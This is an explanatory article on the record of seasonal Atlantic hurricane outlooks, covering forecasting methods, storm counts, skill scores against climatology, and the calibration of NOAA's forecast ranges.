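# What the record of seasonal hurricane outlooks shows about the limits of long-range forecasting

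## What a seasonal hurricane outlook predicts and how it is scored

A seasonal hurricane outlook forecasts how much storm activity one ocean basin will have over a whole season. Forecasters issue it before the season starts or in its first weeks. They predict how many storms will form, how many of those will become hurricanes, and the storms' combined strength and duration, but they do not try to predict the date of any storm. The Atlantic basin, which includes the Caribbean Sea and the Gulf of Mexico, has an official season from 1 June to 30 November, and most of its storms form in August, September and October.

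Seasonal hurricane outlooks are easier to check than most long-range forecasts. Forecasters have published numerical outlooks for the Atlantic every year since 1984, and each winter the outlooks can be compared with the season's storm count. The baseline for judging them is a guess that the coming season will be average. That guess requires no science, so an outlook is useful only to the extent that it is more accurate.

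### Who issues outlooks, and for what

William Gray, a meteorologist at Colorado State University, started issuing seasonal hurricane outlooks, and his team has continued since his death in 2016, now under Philip Klotzbach. *Extended Range Forecast of Atlantic Seasonal Hurricane Activity and Landfall Strike Probability* (Klotzbach, Bell and colleagues, 2026) is from the group's 43rd year of forecasting. The team publishes its first forecast in early April and revises it in June, July and August. NOAA, the US government's weather and ocean agency, has issued its own outlooks since 1998, in May and again in early August. Tropical Storm Risk, a forecasting service in London, starts earliest. It published outlooks for the 2026 season in December 2025 and then in April, May, July and August. Many other groups do similar work, and *Seasonal Tropical Cyclone Forecasting* (2019) describes the methods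 of twelve agencies around the world.

Almost all seasonal hurricane outlooks forecast the same three counts. A named storm has sustained winds of at least 39 miles per hour, a hurricane at least 74, and a major hurricane at least 111. Each major hurricane also counts as a hurricane and a named storm.

The fourth common quantity is accumulated cyclone energy, or ACE. Forecasters calculate it by squaring the top sustained wind, in knots, of every named storm every six hours, adding up the squares for the season and dividing by 10,000. A hurricane that holds 100 knots for a day has four readings, each 10,000 when squared, so it adds 4 units, while a weak storm at 40 knots adds 0.64 units in the same time. The 1991–2020 average for a season is 123.

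A season can have fewer hurricanes than average but above-average ACE. *Summary of 2025 Atlantic Tropical Cyclone Activity* (Klotzbach, Bell and Silvers, 2025) reports that the 2025 season had 5 hurricanes, against an average of 7.2, but an ACE of 133. Three of the five reached Category 5, the top of the scale. A forecast of a slightly busy season would have been right by ACE but wrong by hurricane count.

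Colorado State and Tropical Storm Risk give single numbers, and Colorado State adds a range around each. NOAA gives ranges only, with a 70% probability on each, plus the chances that the season will fall below, near or above normal. Van Meerbeeck and Caesar (2026), in *2026 Atlantic Hurricane Season Outlooks*, set the August forecasts for 2026 side by side, and NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) supplies the outcome:

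| | 1991–2020 average | Colorado State, 5 August (68% range) | Tropical Storm Risk, 7 August | NOAA, 6 August (70% range) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named storms | 14.4 | 9 (7–11) | 10 | 7–13 | 10 |
| Hurricanes | 7.2 | 4 (2–6) | 4 | 2–6 | 1 |
| Major hurricanes | 3.2 | 1 (0–2) | 1 | 0–2 | 1 |

These totals do not forecast damage. Colorado State publishes a probability that a major hurricane will strike the US coast (32% in April 2026, against a long-term average of 43%), but NOAA makes no seasonal landfall forecast because, according to its *2026 Atlantic Hurricane Season Outlook* (2026), the winds that steer a storm toward or away from land are usually predictable only a few days ahead.

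### Why anything can be known months ahead

A forecast in April of storms in September is possible because storms form more readily in some conditions than in others, and several of those conditions depend on the temperature of the upper ocean, which changes over months. The forecast doesn't have to follow individual weather systems, which are unpredictable beyond a week or two.

The strongest year-to-year influence on Atlantic hurricane seasons comes from the tropical Pacific. During El Niño, its central and eastern waters are unusually warm, and the region of heavy thunderstorms over the Pacific shifts east. Colorado State University's *Forecast for 2026 Hurricane Activity* (2026) explains that this shift changes air circulation throughout the tropics and strengthens westerly winds high above the Atlantic. Because the winds near the surface there blow from the east, this increases vertical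 wind shear, the difference between the winds at heights of roughly 1.5 and 12 kilometres. Shear tilts a young storm and pulls its warm core apart. La Niña, the cool phase, has the opposite effects.

El Niño has a large effect on Atlantic hurricane seasons. According to NOAA, past seasons with a strong El Niño at their peak produced 6 to 11 named storms and 2 to 4 hurricanes.

A warm Atlantic also favors hurricanes because it feeds heat and moisture into storms. Warm water lowers the air pressure above it, which weakens the trade winds, the steady easterlies of the tropics. Weaker trades evaporate less water and stir up less cold water from below, which lets the surface warm further, so unusual warmth in March has some tendency to last until August.

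Hurricane activity depends on how warm the Atlantic is compared with the rest of the tropics, because air tends to rise over the warmest water and sink elsewhere. In June 2026 the strip of ocean between West Africa and the Caribbean where most major hurricanes develop was 0.17°C above its average. NOAA still treated that as neutral or even slightly unfavourable for hurricanes, because the tropics as a whole were exceptionally warm. Sahel rainfall and Saharan dust have smaller effects.

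Forecasting hurricanes in April largely means forecasting the oceans in August, which gets easier as August approaches. The first thing to ask about a forecast is therefore its lead time, meaning how long before the peak of the season it appears. Tropical Storm Risk's December forecast for the 2026 season put ACE at 125, almost exactly average. By April, with El Niño expected, the figure was 66. *Pre-Season Forecast Update for North Atlantic Hurricane Activity in 2026* (Lea, 2026) put it at 55 in late May. Colorado State's forecast fell from 90 in April to 70 in June and 50 in August. Spring hurricane forecasts are difficult because forecasts of El Niño are especially uncertain then.

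Some of the factors that shape a season have no known slow-changing cause. Between 29 August and 16 September 2025, normally the busiest weeks of the year, the Atlantic had no named storms, for the first time since 1992. Klotzbach and colleagues attributed the lull to dry, stable air, to troughs of low pressure high in the atmosphere that increased wind shear, and to sinking air over Africa. These conditions vary over weeks, and Lea lists the same kind of high-altitude troughs, along with outbreaks of Saharan air, among the factors that are impossible to predict at seasonal range. Lea adds that even identical climate conditions can produce different amounts of activity.

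### Three ways of forecasting

The oldest method is statistical. Forecasters find preseason measurements that correlated with how active past hurricane seasons were, fit an equation to them, and enter this year's values. Colorado State's April equation uses sea temperatures in the eastern Atlantic and western Pacific and the wind about 12 kilometres above the subtropical Atlantic, all from the first three months of the year. Tropical Storm Risk also uses equations, but its two inputs are predictions of Atlantic sea temperature and trade-wind speed at the height of the season.

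The statistical method's weakness is that past relationships can fade. Colorado State's early forecasts relied heavily on West African rainfall and the quasi-biennial oscillation, a reversal of stratospheric winds above the equator that recurs roughly every two years. Klotzbach and colleagues report that both signals have worked less well in recent years and that the Colorado State team has replaced them.

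The second method uses a climate model, a simulation of the atmosphere and ocean that starts from current observations and runs forward several months. Forecasters run it many times from slightly different starting points and count the storms that appear in the simulated seasons. Britain's national weather service, the Met Office, uses this method. Its *North Atlantic tropical storm seasonal forecast 2025* (2025) gave 16 named storms as the most likely number, with a 70% chance of 12 to 20, and 13 formed.

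A hybrid outlook combines a climate model with a statistical equation. Climate models predict large patches of warm or cool water better than individual hurricanes, so the forecaster takes only the model's forecast of August ocean temperatures and uses the equation to estimate storm activity from it. Colorado State has done this since 2019. It now uses models from three European centres and takes two temperatures from each, one for the equatorial Pacific and one for the North Atlantic.

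The methods can disagree, as they did in April 2026. Colorado State's statistical equation gave an ACE of 135, a little above average, while the three hybrids gave 80, 89 and 93. The team also averaged the ACE of four past seasons it judged similar to the coming one, which gave 87, and for the first time consulted a machine-learning climate model, whose predicted winds pointed to a quiet season. It then issued a forecast of 90. Klotzbach and colleagues explain that they gave the statistical result less weight because a moderate or strong El Niño looked likely. That was sensible, but it means that the published forecast includes human judgement, so testing the equation alone does not test the forecasts that people received.

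### How storms are counted

Scoring a forecast requires a reliable count of storms, and the reliability of the Atlantic count depends heavily on the year. The official database goes back to 1851, but the US Signal Corps began to catalogue Atlantic hurricanes systematically only in 1878. Before 1944, a storm entered the record mainly if it came ashore or a ship met it (Vecchi and Knutson 2008). Reconnaissance aircraft began observing storms as well in 1944. RealClimate (2008) dates the next break in the record to December 1966, with the first geostationary weather satellite. It also mentions a disputed third break in 2002, when a new satellite sensor began to reveal weak storms that forecasters would earlier have missed.

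In 1870, a storm that stayed in mid-ocean could easily go unseen. In *Changes in Atlantic major hurricane frequency since the late-19th century*, Vecchi, Landsea and colleagues (2021) estimated how many hurricanes were missed by comparing tracks from 1972 to 2019, when satellites covered the whole Atlantic, with the known positions of ships in each earlier year. They counted a hurricane as missed if its hurricane-force winds would have reached no ship or coast. By this estimate, observers missed about three hurricanes a year between 1860 and 1880, and about one major hurricane a year for most of the period before satellites. The estimated number missed rises again during both world wars, from which fewer ship reports survive. Adding the missing storms to the record removes most of the apparent long-term increase in Atlantic hurricanes.

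Not everyone accepts corrections of that size. In *Atlantic tropical cyclones downscaled from climate reanalyses show increasing activity* (2021), the meteorologist Kerry Emanuel generated storms from reconstructions of past weather instead of using ship tracks. He found a real increase in activity over 150 years. He suggests that the ship-based method may underestimate how many storms ships would have noticed, or that storms may have moved into waters where ships used to be scarce. Both approaches indicate that the record before 1900 is missing some storms.

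The dispute has a limited effect on judging outlooks, because every forecast since 1984 falls in the satellite era, when storm records are reliable except for a few brief, weak storms that only recent instruments pick up. Those storms raise the count of named storms but add very little to ACE. The old undercount still affects outlooks through long-term averages that reach back before 1966 and through equations that forecasters fit to early data.

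### Climatology and the skill score

Forecasters call the average-season guess climatology. There is more than one average, though, and the choice affects how good a forecast looks.

The usual norm is a fixed 30-year mean, currently 1991–2020, which NOAA updates every ten years. Another is the mean of the previous ten seasons, which moves forward every year. Lea puts the 2016–2025 mean at 8.2 hurricanes and an ACE of 149, well above the 30-year figures of 7.2 and 122. Tropical Storm Risk's December forecast of an ACE of 125 for 2026 was therefore for an ordinary season by the 30-year norm but a rather quiet one by the ten-year norm.

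Even experts can mistake which median an outlook uses. NOAA's August outlook for 2026 gave the range for accumulated cyclone energy (ACE) as 30–90% "of the median". Van Meerbeeck and Caesar list the range as 38 to 113, which matches the 1991–2020 median of 125.5. But the season classes in NOAA's *Atlantic Hurricane Outlook Background* are based on the 1951–2020 median of 96.7, which gives a range of 29 to 87.

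The averages differ so much because the Atlantic became active in 1995 and has mostly stayed so. By NOAA's 1951–2020 standard, 22 of the 31 seasons from 1995 to 2025 were above normal, so a forecast of "above normal" every year would have been right 71% of the time. A long average that includes the quiet decades before 1995 is therefore easy for a modern forecaster to beat. The ten-year mean is harder to beat because it already reflects the change, and anyone could have calculated it at the time of the forecast. The website Seasonal Hurricane Predictions, which collects outlooks from many groups, scores them against both a 1951–2000 mean and the previous ten years.

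The comparison itself goes through the mean squared error. For each season, subtract the observed number from the forecast and square the difference; then average the squares over all the seasons. Do the same for climatology. The skill score is

skill score = 1 − (mean squared error of the forecast ÷ mean squared error of climatology)

A perfect forecast scores 1, one that only matches climatology scores 0, and one that does worse than climatology scores below 0. Some groups report the score as a percentage.

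Here are three invented seasons, with a climatology of 7 hurricanes:

| Season | Observed | Forecast | Squared error | Climatology | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| B | 8 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| C | 11 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 16 |
| Mean | | | 4.67 | | 8.67 |

The skill score is 1 − 4.67/8.67, or 0.46. The forecaster was never exactly right, but leaned the right way each time.

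If the baseline were 6, as it might be if the average came from quieter decades, its squared errors would be 4, 4 and 25, and the same three forecasts would score 0.58. If the baseline stayed at 7 but the forecaster had predicted 5 for season C instead of 8, that error of 6 would add 36 to the forecaster's sum of squared errors. The score would drop to −0.58, even though the other two forecasts were unchanged. Because squaring gives large misses much more weight, a single one can decide the score over a short record.

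The University of Arizona (2026) uses absolute rather than squared errors and compares their average with that of a five-year mean. Many studies report the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, which is a more lenient measure because it ignores a constant error. Someone who predicted exactly five storms too many every year would have a perfect correlation but a poor skill score.

The outlooks improve from April to August by most of these measures. *Seasonal Tropical Cyclone Forecasting* rates the skill of the real-time Atlantic forecasts of 2003–2018 as low in April, modest in June and good in August.

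### The rate and the count

A seasonal hurricane forecaster tries to predict the rate, which is the average number of hurricanes to expect under a season's conditions. El Niño, sea temperature and the trade winds affect this rate. Observers see only the count, which is the number of hurricanes that actually form. The count could differ from the rate even if the forecaster knew everything about the oceans and winds that could be known in advance, because chance affects which disturbances grow into hurricanes and which fall apart.

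If storms form independently of one another at a given rate, the counts follow the Poisson distribution. The probability of exactly k storms at a rate of λ is

P(k) = λ^k × e^(−λ) ÷ k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. The variance of the counts, which is their average squared distance from the mean, equals the rate.

Suppose a forecaster knows that the rate is exactly 7 hurricanes a season, which is close to the Atlantic's long-term average. The best single forecast is 7, but it will be exactly right in only 15% of seasons. Another 17% of seasons will have 4 hurricanes or fewer, which most people would call quiet, and 17% will have 10 or more, which they would call very busy. So about one season in three will look like a serious miss, even though the forecaster made no mistake. The average squared error is 7, which means a typical miss of 2.6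 hurricanes. No forecaster can reduce that error without knowing more than the rate, and this limits how high the skill score can go.

Forecasters build this randomness into their ranges. In April 2026, Colorado State forecast 6 hurricanes, with a 68% range of 4 to 8. Klotzbach and colleagues say they fit a Poisson distribution to the hurricane numbers. A Poisson distribution with a rate of exactly 6 puts 70% of seasons in the range from 4 to 8, so the published range is about as wide as chance alone would make it and allows little for error in the forecast rate.

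The 2026 season ended with one hurricane, after both Colorado State and Tropical Storm Risk had forecast four in their August outlooks. At a rate of four, the probability of one hurricane or none is 9%, so the result was unusual but does not refute the forecasts. At the climatological rate of seven, the probability is under 1%, so the forecasters were clearly right to predict fewer than average. But at a rate of two it is 41%, and one season's count cannot show whether the forecasts should have been even lower or whether fewer hurricanes formed by chance.

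## Forty years of issued forecasts compared with climatology

Forecasts issued in early August have a good record against climatology, but those issued in April do not. Forecasts from late May and June fall in between, and their measured skill depends heavily on the years and baseline used for scoring.

Most of the people who have scored these forecasts also helped to make them. Christopher Landsea, for instance, co-wrote an early verification of Colorado State's forecasts and many of the forecasts themselves. This matters less than in many fields because the forecasts and storm counts are public, so anyone can repeat the calculations.

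### Colorado State's first 25 seasons

Owens and Landsea (2003), in *Assessing the Skill of Operational Atlantic Seasonal Tropical Cyclone Forecasts*, scored the June and August forecasts for 1984 to 2001 against two baselines. The first was a fixed climatology of 9.2 named storms, 5.7 hurricanes and 2.2 major hurricanes a season, averaged over the years from 1944 until the forecasts began. The second was persistence, the guess that each season will repeat the one before. Persistence had a larger typical error (the square root of the mean squared error), 5.0 named storms against 4.0 for climatology, because it missed badly whenever activity jumped, as it did from the quiet 1994 season to the very busy 1995 one.

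The study also separated the output of Colorado State's equations from the team's final forecasts. Each year the team adjusted the equations' numbers to allow for influences that the equations left out, and from 1994 it also looked at what had happened in similar past seasons. Owens and Landsea report the ratios of squared errors, which convert into these skill scores against climatology:

| | Equations, June | Final forecast, June | Equations, August | Final forecast, August |
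|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named storms | −0.01 | +0.42 | +0.41 | +0.66 |
| Hurricanes | −0.59 | +0.25 | +0.18 | +0.45 |
| Major hurricanes | −0.45 | +0.22 | +0.17 | +0.47 |

In June the equations were no better than climatology for named storms and much worse for hurricanes, so all of the skill at that lead time came from the forecasters' adjustments. By August the equations had some skill, and the adjustments improved on them. The final August forecast came within two named storms of the outcome in 67% of seasons, compared with 22% for climatology.

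The comparison covered only 18 seasons, and only 12 for major hurricanes, which the team began to forecast in 1990. Of the improvements over climatology in the table, only that of the final August forecast of named storms was statistically significant at the 95% level. The forecasts did better on correlation, a more lenient measure. The final June forecasts accounted for 36% of the year-to-year variance in named storms and 24% of that in hurricanes, and the final August forecasts accounted for 65% and 44%. All four results were significant at the 95% level. Owens and Landsea also tried a climatology updated every year, which made little difference.

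*Twenty‐five years of Atlantic basin seasonal hurricane forecasts (1984–2008)* (Klotzbach and Gray, 2009) added seven seasons and replaced persistence as the baseline with the means of the previous three, five and ten years. For most quantities, the June and August forecasts had smaller mean squared errors than any of these means. Klotzbach and Gray, who by then ran the forecasts together, called the improvements modest.

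### How skill changes from April to August

NOAA began issuing outlooks the year after Colorado State's 1997 forecast failed badly. In *Verification of 12 years of NOAA seasonal hurricane forecasts*, a conference paper for the American Meteorological Society, Blake, Pasch and Bell compared NOAA's first 12 years of outlooks with the forecasts of Colorado State and Tropical Storm Risk. They used the mean of the previous five seasons as their baseline, as a World Meteorological Organization panel had recommended. For the August forecasts, they counted only storms that formed after 1 August and subtracted earlier storms from the forecast totals.

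NOAA's May forecasts were only slightly more accurate than the five-year mean, and the improvement was statistically significant only for ACE. The August forecasts reduced the mean squared error by 32% to 62%, depending on the quantity (a skill score of 0.32 to 0.62). This reduced the average error by about one storm. In May, Colorado State's forecasts were about as accurate as NOAA's, and Tropical Storm Risk's were somewhat less accurate. In August, NOAA's were the most accurate of the three.

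The comparison between the groups is approximate. NOAA publishes ranges, so Blake and colleagues used the midpoints. For Colorado State, they had to use another index of total activity in place of ACE. For the years before 2003, they used ACE forecasts that Tropical Storm Risk had reconstructed afterwards, so that part of the record was not a real-time test.

Colorado State has published April forecasts since 1995, and they have done much worse than those it issues later in the year. *A Statistical/Dynamical Model for North Atlantic Seasonal Hurricane Prediction* (Klotzbach, Caron and Bell) summarizes a 2017 evaluation by members of all three groups, which found that the June and August forecasts had beaten a long-term climatology and the five- and ten-year means, but that the April forecasts had yet to show any long-term skill in real time. In its April 2024 forecast, Colorado State described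 the skill of the prediction as low.

Two comparisons include all three groups over the same years. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *Skill* page, on the Seasonal Hurricane Predictions website, covers 2003 to 2015, when the groups used fairly similar methods. Every group's skill rises against both of the site's baselines as the season's peak approaches. Lea and Wood (2023), in *April Forecast Update for North Atlantic Hurricane Activity in 2023*, extend the comparison to 2022. They find that skill is low in December, begins to rise only after April, and is moderate to good by early August. The differences between the groups are mostly small.

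Tropical Storm Risk publishes the skill of its past forecasts with each new one. *April Forecast Update for North Atlantic Hurricane Activity in 2026* (Lea, 2026) gives the April scores, and *August Forecast Update for North Atlantic Hurricane Activity in 2025* (Lea, 2025) gives the August scores. The baseline is the mean of the previous ten seasons.

| Tropical Storm Risk's forecasts | Named storms | Hurricanes | Major hurricanes | ACE |
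|---|---|---|---|---|
| April (2003–2025) | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Late May | 0% | 13% | 8% | 2% |
| Early August (2003–2024) | 56% | 49% | 45% | 32% |

The group appears to print negative scores as zero, since its scores include many exact zeros and no negative numbers. Lea labels the late-May scores 2016–2025, but that period is doubtful because the group's May forecasts of ACE for those ten seasons were much worse than the ten-year mean, with a skill score of about −0.5. The label should probably read 2003–2025.

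Almost all of the improvement therefore comes between late May and early August, after the spring uncertainty about El Niño has passed. A later forecast is not always better, though. In 2024 Colorado State forecast an ACE of 210 in April and raised it to 230 in August, but the actual figure was 162. Colorado State judged its April and June forecasts the best of that year.

Over a shorter record, the University of Arizona's forecasts have been more accurate than the mean of the previous five seasons for major hurricanes and named storms, but less accurate for ACE. *June update 2026 hurricane season* (Zeng and Davis, 2026) gives the average absolute errors of the group's issued forecasts as 43.4 units of ACE and 0.8 major hurricanes since 2017, and 4.6 named storms since 2019. Predicting the five-season mean every year through 2025 would have given average errors of about 38 units, 1.3 major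 hurricanes and 5.5 named storms.

### Colorado State's named storms, 2000 to 2026

A single long series shows the effect of the baseline most clearly. NOAA's *Seasonal Forecasts Verification* lists each season's outcome from 2000 to 2024 beside early and August forecasts from Colorado State and Tropical Storm Risk and, from 2001 on, NOAA. Later reports extend Colorado State's record to 2026. Klotzbach and colleagues report that it forecast 17 named storms for 2025 in April and 16 in August, and that 13 formed. For 2026 it forecast 13 in April (Klotzbach and colleagues) and 9 in August (Cooper, 2026, *CSU Releases Final 2026 Atlantic Hurricane Season Update*). NOAA counted 10 that season.

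The 27 seasons averaged 16.0 named storms. Colorado State's early forecasts had a mean squared error of 32.6, or a typical miss of 5.7 storms. Its August forecasts had a mean squared error of 12.0, or a typical miss of 3.5 storms. The August forecast was closer than the early one in 17 seasons, further away in 4 and equally close in 6.

An error of 32.6 has to be judged against an alternative forecast. For years Colorado State compared each season with the 1950–2000 average, which Insurance Journal's *Colorado Researchers Admit Missing Hurricane Prediction* gives as 9.6 named storms and 5.9 hurricanes. Predicting 9.6 named storms every year from 2000 to 2026 would have produced a mean squared error of 65.6. Against that baseline, the early forecasts have a skill score of 1 − 32.6/65.6, or +0.50, which looks impressive.

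But the early forecasts averaged 14 storms, and forecasting 14 every year would have scored +0.56. Colorado State beat the old mean because it knew that the Atlantic had become busier. Its attempts to tell one season from another made its score slightly worse.

A baseline of 16.0, the average of the 27 seasons, removes that advantage. The baseline's mean squared error is the variance of the counts, 24.7, so the early forecasts score 1 − 32.6/24.7, or −0.32. This test is too hard, because nobody in 2000 could have known the average of the next 27 seasons.

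The mean of the previous ten seasons is a fairer baseline than either. NOAA's table starts in 2000, so the first season with ten predecessors is 2010. The baseline is 15.1 storms for 2010 and 18.1 for 2026. Over these 17 seasons, the ten-year mean had a mean squared error of 29.3. Colorado State's early forecasts had 31.4 and its August forecasts 11.2, which gives scores of −0.07 and +0.62. The early forecasts were about as accurate as the ten-year mean, and the August forecasts were far more accurate.

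The early forecasts contained a little information about individual seasons. Their correlation with the outcomes over all 27 seasons was 0.23, compared with 0.75 for the August forecasts. The early forecasts were two storms too low on average, so even with that bias corrected, they could account for about 5% of the variance in the counts.

The early forecasts scored below zero partly because they varied too much from year to year. Their standard deviation was 3.4 storms, but their correlation of 0.23 with the outcomes justified only about 1.1. Averaging each early forecast with the ten-year mean would have raised their score for 2010–2026 from −0.07 to +0.10. This gain is small, and the adjustment was tried only after the outcomes were known.

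The other two groups have similar records. For 2010 to 2024, the seasons in NOAA's table that have ten earlier seasons to average, the August forecasts scored +0.56 for Colorado State, +0.55 for NOAA and +0.53 for Tropical Storm Risk against the ten-year mean. The early forecasts scored −0.25, +0.01 and −0.08. Adding 2025 and 2026 raises the early scores to −0.07, +0.17 and +0.09, mainly because all three groups expected a quiet 2026. NOAA, for example, forecast 8 to 14 named storms that May. Colorado State's early forecasts score lowest, but they come out more than a month before the other two groups' forecasts, so the ranking is weak evidence of who forecasts best.

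### Hurricanes and ACE

Named storms are the easiest count to compare but not the most important, and Colorado State calls ACE its primary forecast metric. The choice of metric affected the verdict on the 2025 forecast. The team's August forecast was too high by three hurricanes but by only 7 units of ACE, and Klotzbach and colleagues called it successful.

The table below repeats the calculation for hurricanes and ACE. The ACE scores end with the 2025 season. Lea and Wood put average ACE for 1950–2022 at 105, which implies an average of about 95 for 1950–2000, the old mean used here.

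| Colorado State's forecasts | | Against the 1950–2000 mean | Against the period's own mean | Against the previous ten years (from 2010) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named storms | Early | +0.50 | −0.32 | −0.07 |
| | August | +0.82 | +0.52 | +0.62 |
| Hurricanes | Early | −0.02 | −0.23 | −0.08 |
| | August | +0.55 | +0.46 | +0.49 |
| ACE | Early | −0.02 | −0.45 | −0.36 |
| | August | +0.41 | +0.17 | +0.14 |

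The early forecasts scored +0.50 only for named storms. For hurricanes and ACE, they failed to beat the old mean, even though it was decades out of date. That mean was much easier to beat for named storms because their average number rose by two thirds between the second half of the 20th century and 2000–2026, from 9.6 to 16.0, while the average number of hurricanes rose only from 5.9 to 7.4.

ACE is the hardest of the three to forecast. Colorado State's early forecasts of it correlated at only 0.09 with the outcomes, and their typical error was 65 units, compared with 54 for predicting the period's own mean every year. Even the August forecasts, with a typical error of 49, were only slightly better than that mean. Two seasons accounted for more than a third of the early forecasts' total squared error. Colorado State forecast 165 for 2013, when the actual value was 36, and 75 for 2017, when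 it was 225.

The 2026 season alone will improve these scores substantially. Colorado State forecast an ACE of 90 in April and 50 in August, both well below the ten-year mean of about 150. The season had only one hurricane, so its final ACE must also be far below that mean. If it is between 25 and 50, the early score against the previous ten years will rise from −0.36 to about −0.1, and the August score from +0.14 to about +0.3.

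### How uncertain the scores are

August forecasts have an advantage over the baselines because their totals include storms that have already formed. Tropical Storm Risk's August 2026 forecast of 10 named storms included two that had already been named, according to Artemis (2026), a news site for the insurance industry. This inflates the August scores for named storms, but it cannot explain all of the skill, because Blake and colleagues still found scores of at least 0.32 after removing the early storms. The advantage is smaller for ACE, because about 86% of an average season's ACE comes from August to October. This may partly explain why the August score for ACE is lower.

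NOAA says the table's early forecasts date from May or June, but it labels Colorado State's early column "April". The 2025 and 2026 forecasts are definitely from April. If some of the others are from June, the scores make the April forecasts look slightly better than they were.

Two very busy seasons, 2005 with 28 named storms and 2020 with 30, account for 48% of the early forecasts' total squared error over the 27 seasons and 51% of the variance in the counts. Without them, the August score against the period's own mean drops from +0.52 to +0.25, and the early score from −0.32 to −0.54. In both years the August forecast was still too low, at 20 and 24, but Colorado State had raised it by 7 and 8 storms since the spring. About half of the August advantage on this test therefore comes from recognizing two extreme seasons once they were under way. That matters because people most want to know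 about extreme seasons, but in more ordinary years the August forecast has been a modest improvement on the average.

Single seasons also move the fairer test against the ten-year mean:

| Season | Named storms | Early forecast | August forecast | Mean of previous ten seasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 19 | 10 | 14 | 15.9 |
| 2014 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 16.4 |
| 2020 | 30 | 16 | 24 | 15.5 |
| 2026 | 10 | 13 | 9 | 18.1 |

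Leaving out 2012 raises the early score from −0.07 to +0.07, and leaving out 2014 instead lowers it to −0.25. The August score stays well above zero whichever season is left out. The largest change comes from leaving out 2020, which lowers it from +0.62 to +0.46. If the seasons are independent, the standard error is roughly 0.28 for the early score and 0.14 for the August score. So the August forecasts almost certainly have skill, while the early ones could be somewhat better than the ten-year mean or considerably worse.

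Each season is closer to one test of the forecasts than to three, because the three groups watch the same oceans, consult many of the same models, and tend to miss in the same direction by similar amounts. Before the 2005 season they forecast 13, 13.5 and 14 named storms, and before 2020 they forecast 16, 16 and 17.

The main strength of this record is that nobody could adjust the forecasts after seeing the outcome. It also covers the forecasts people received, including the forecasters' judgement, which Owens and Landsea found very important. But it mixes many methods. Colorado State introduced new models in 1992, 1993, 1994, 1996 and 1997, and has changed them several times since. An average over 27 seasons therefore partly reflects equations that nobody uses any more, and if the present method is better than its predecessors, the record might not show it for a long time.

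We also cannot tell from the scores why the April forecasts do badly. The forecasters may be using poor methods, or the information they need may not exist in April.

Klotzbach and colleagues write that success requires "sustained demonstration of real-time forecast skill over a decade or more", along with good results on past data. A decade or two is long enough to detect skill as large as that of the August forecasts, but far too short to detect the small amount that April forecasts might have. If scores for the early forecasts keep varying as they have since 2010, it would take roughly 500 seasons to distinguish a true skill score of 0.1 from zero.

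## Whether the stated ranges and probabilities held

From 2009 to 2026, NOAA's May ranges for named storms, hurricanes and major hurricanes contained the outcome 38 times out of 54, or 70%, which matches the probability NOAA gives for them. This is good evidence that the forecasters stated their uncertainty accurately, but weak evidence of skill, because the same named-storm range every year would have been right just as often.

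### How to score a range or a probability

A single number is a poor way to forecast something as noisy as a hurricane count. Colorado State forecast 17 named storms for 2025, but a reader can't judge from that figure alone whether 13 would be a surprise. Saunders, Klotzbach and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Probability and Causes of the Surprisingly Active 2018 North Atlantic Hurricane Season*, argue that outlooks often leave their uncertainty unclear, which makes them less useful and adds to the public impression of forecast "busts".

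Anyone can check forecast ranges that have a stated probability by measuring their coverage, the share of ranges that contain the outcome. A forecaster's 70% ranges are well calibrated if they contain the outcome about 70% of the time. Coverage of 95% would also be a fault, because the ranges would be wider than they needed to be.

Calibration is easy to achieve with wide ranges, so forecasts also need sharpness, or narrow ranges. The forecasts for 2013 show the trade-off. The archive of FSU COAPS, a research centre at Florida State University, lists a 70% range of 4 to 14 hurricanes from the Met Office, 5 to 10 from the centre, and 7 to 11 from NOAA. Two hurricanes formed. All three ranges missed, NOAA's by five hurricanes and the Met Office's, which was two and a half times as wide, by two, but both misses count the same towards coverage.

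For the probability of a single event, such as an above-normal season, the usual measure is the Brier score. It is the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The score rewards honesty. If the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who states 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21, while one who exaggerates to 100% can expect 0.30.

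NOAA gives probabilities for three ordered categories: below, near and above normal. The ranked probability score extends the Brier score to such cases, and penalizes a forecast more when it puts its probability further from the category that occurred. Add the squared error of the probability of "below normal" to the squared error of the probability of "below or near normal". The 2026 season, with an ACE of only about 20, was below normal, so both of those should have been 100%:

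| Forecast for 2026 | Below | Near | Above | Ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOAA, May | 55% | 35% | 10% | 0.45² + 0.10² = 0.21 |
| NOAA, August | 75% | 20% | 5% | 0.25² + 0.05² = 0.07 |
| Frequencies of 1995–2025 | 13% | 16% | 71% | 0.87² + 0.71² = 1.26 |

Both outlooks did far better than a forecast based on the frequencies of the previous 31 seasons would have. But telling whether 55% or 75% was the right probability requires forecasts from many seasons.

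### NOAA's ranges

NOAA (2026) expects activity to fall within its ranges in 7 out of 10 seasons "with similar conditions and uncertainties". No season repeats, so the only way to check this is to pool different seasons and count how often activity fell within the ranges.

The counts in an outlook are linked. Goldenberg (2004), in *How has the official U.S. Government (NOAA) seasonal hurricane outlook done*, explained that NOAA at the time first forecast a range of ACE, then took its storm-count ranges from past seasons with ACE in that range. Goldenberg reported that the ACE range had been right every year since 1998, but warned that all three count ranges would rarely be right in the same season.

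NOAA's May ranges were initially too narrow. Blake and colleagues found that in the seasons up to 2009 the ranges contained the outcome less often than the 70% target. They recommended widening the May ranges, which were about as wide as the August ones even though forecasters know less in May. The May range for named storms went from 12–15 in 2005 and 13–16 in 2006 to 14–23 in 2010.

The table gives NOAA's May ranges for 12 seasons since 2009, each followed by the outcome. Bold marks an outcome outside the range.

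| Season | Named storms | Hurricanes | Major hurricanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 9–14: 9 | 4–7: **3** | 1–3: 2 |
| 2010 | 14–23: 19 | 8–14: 12 | 3–7: 5 |
| 2011 | 12–18: **19** | 6–10: 7 | 3–6: 4 |
| 2013 | 13–20: 14 | 7–11: **2** | midpoint 4.5: **0** |
| 2015 | 6–11: 11 | 3–6: 4 | 0–2: 2 |
| 2017 | 11–17: 17 | 5–9: **10** | 2–4: **6** |
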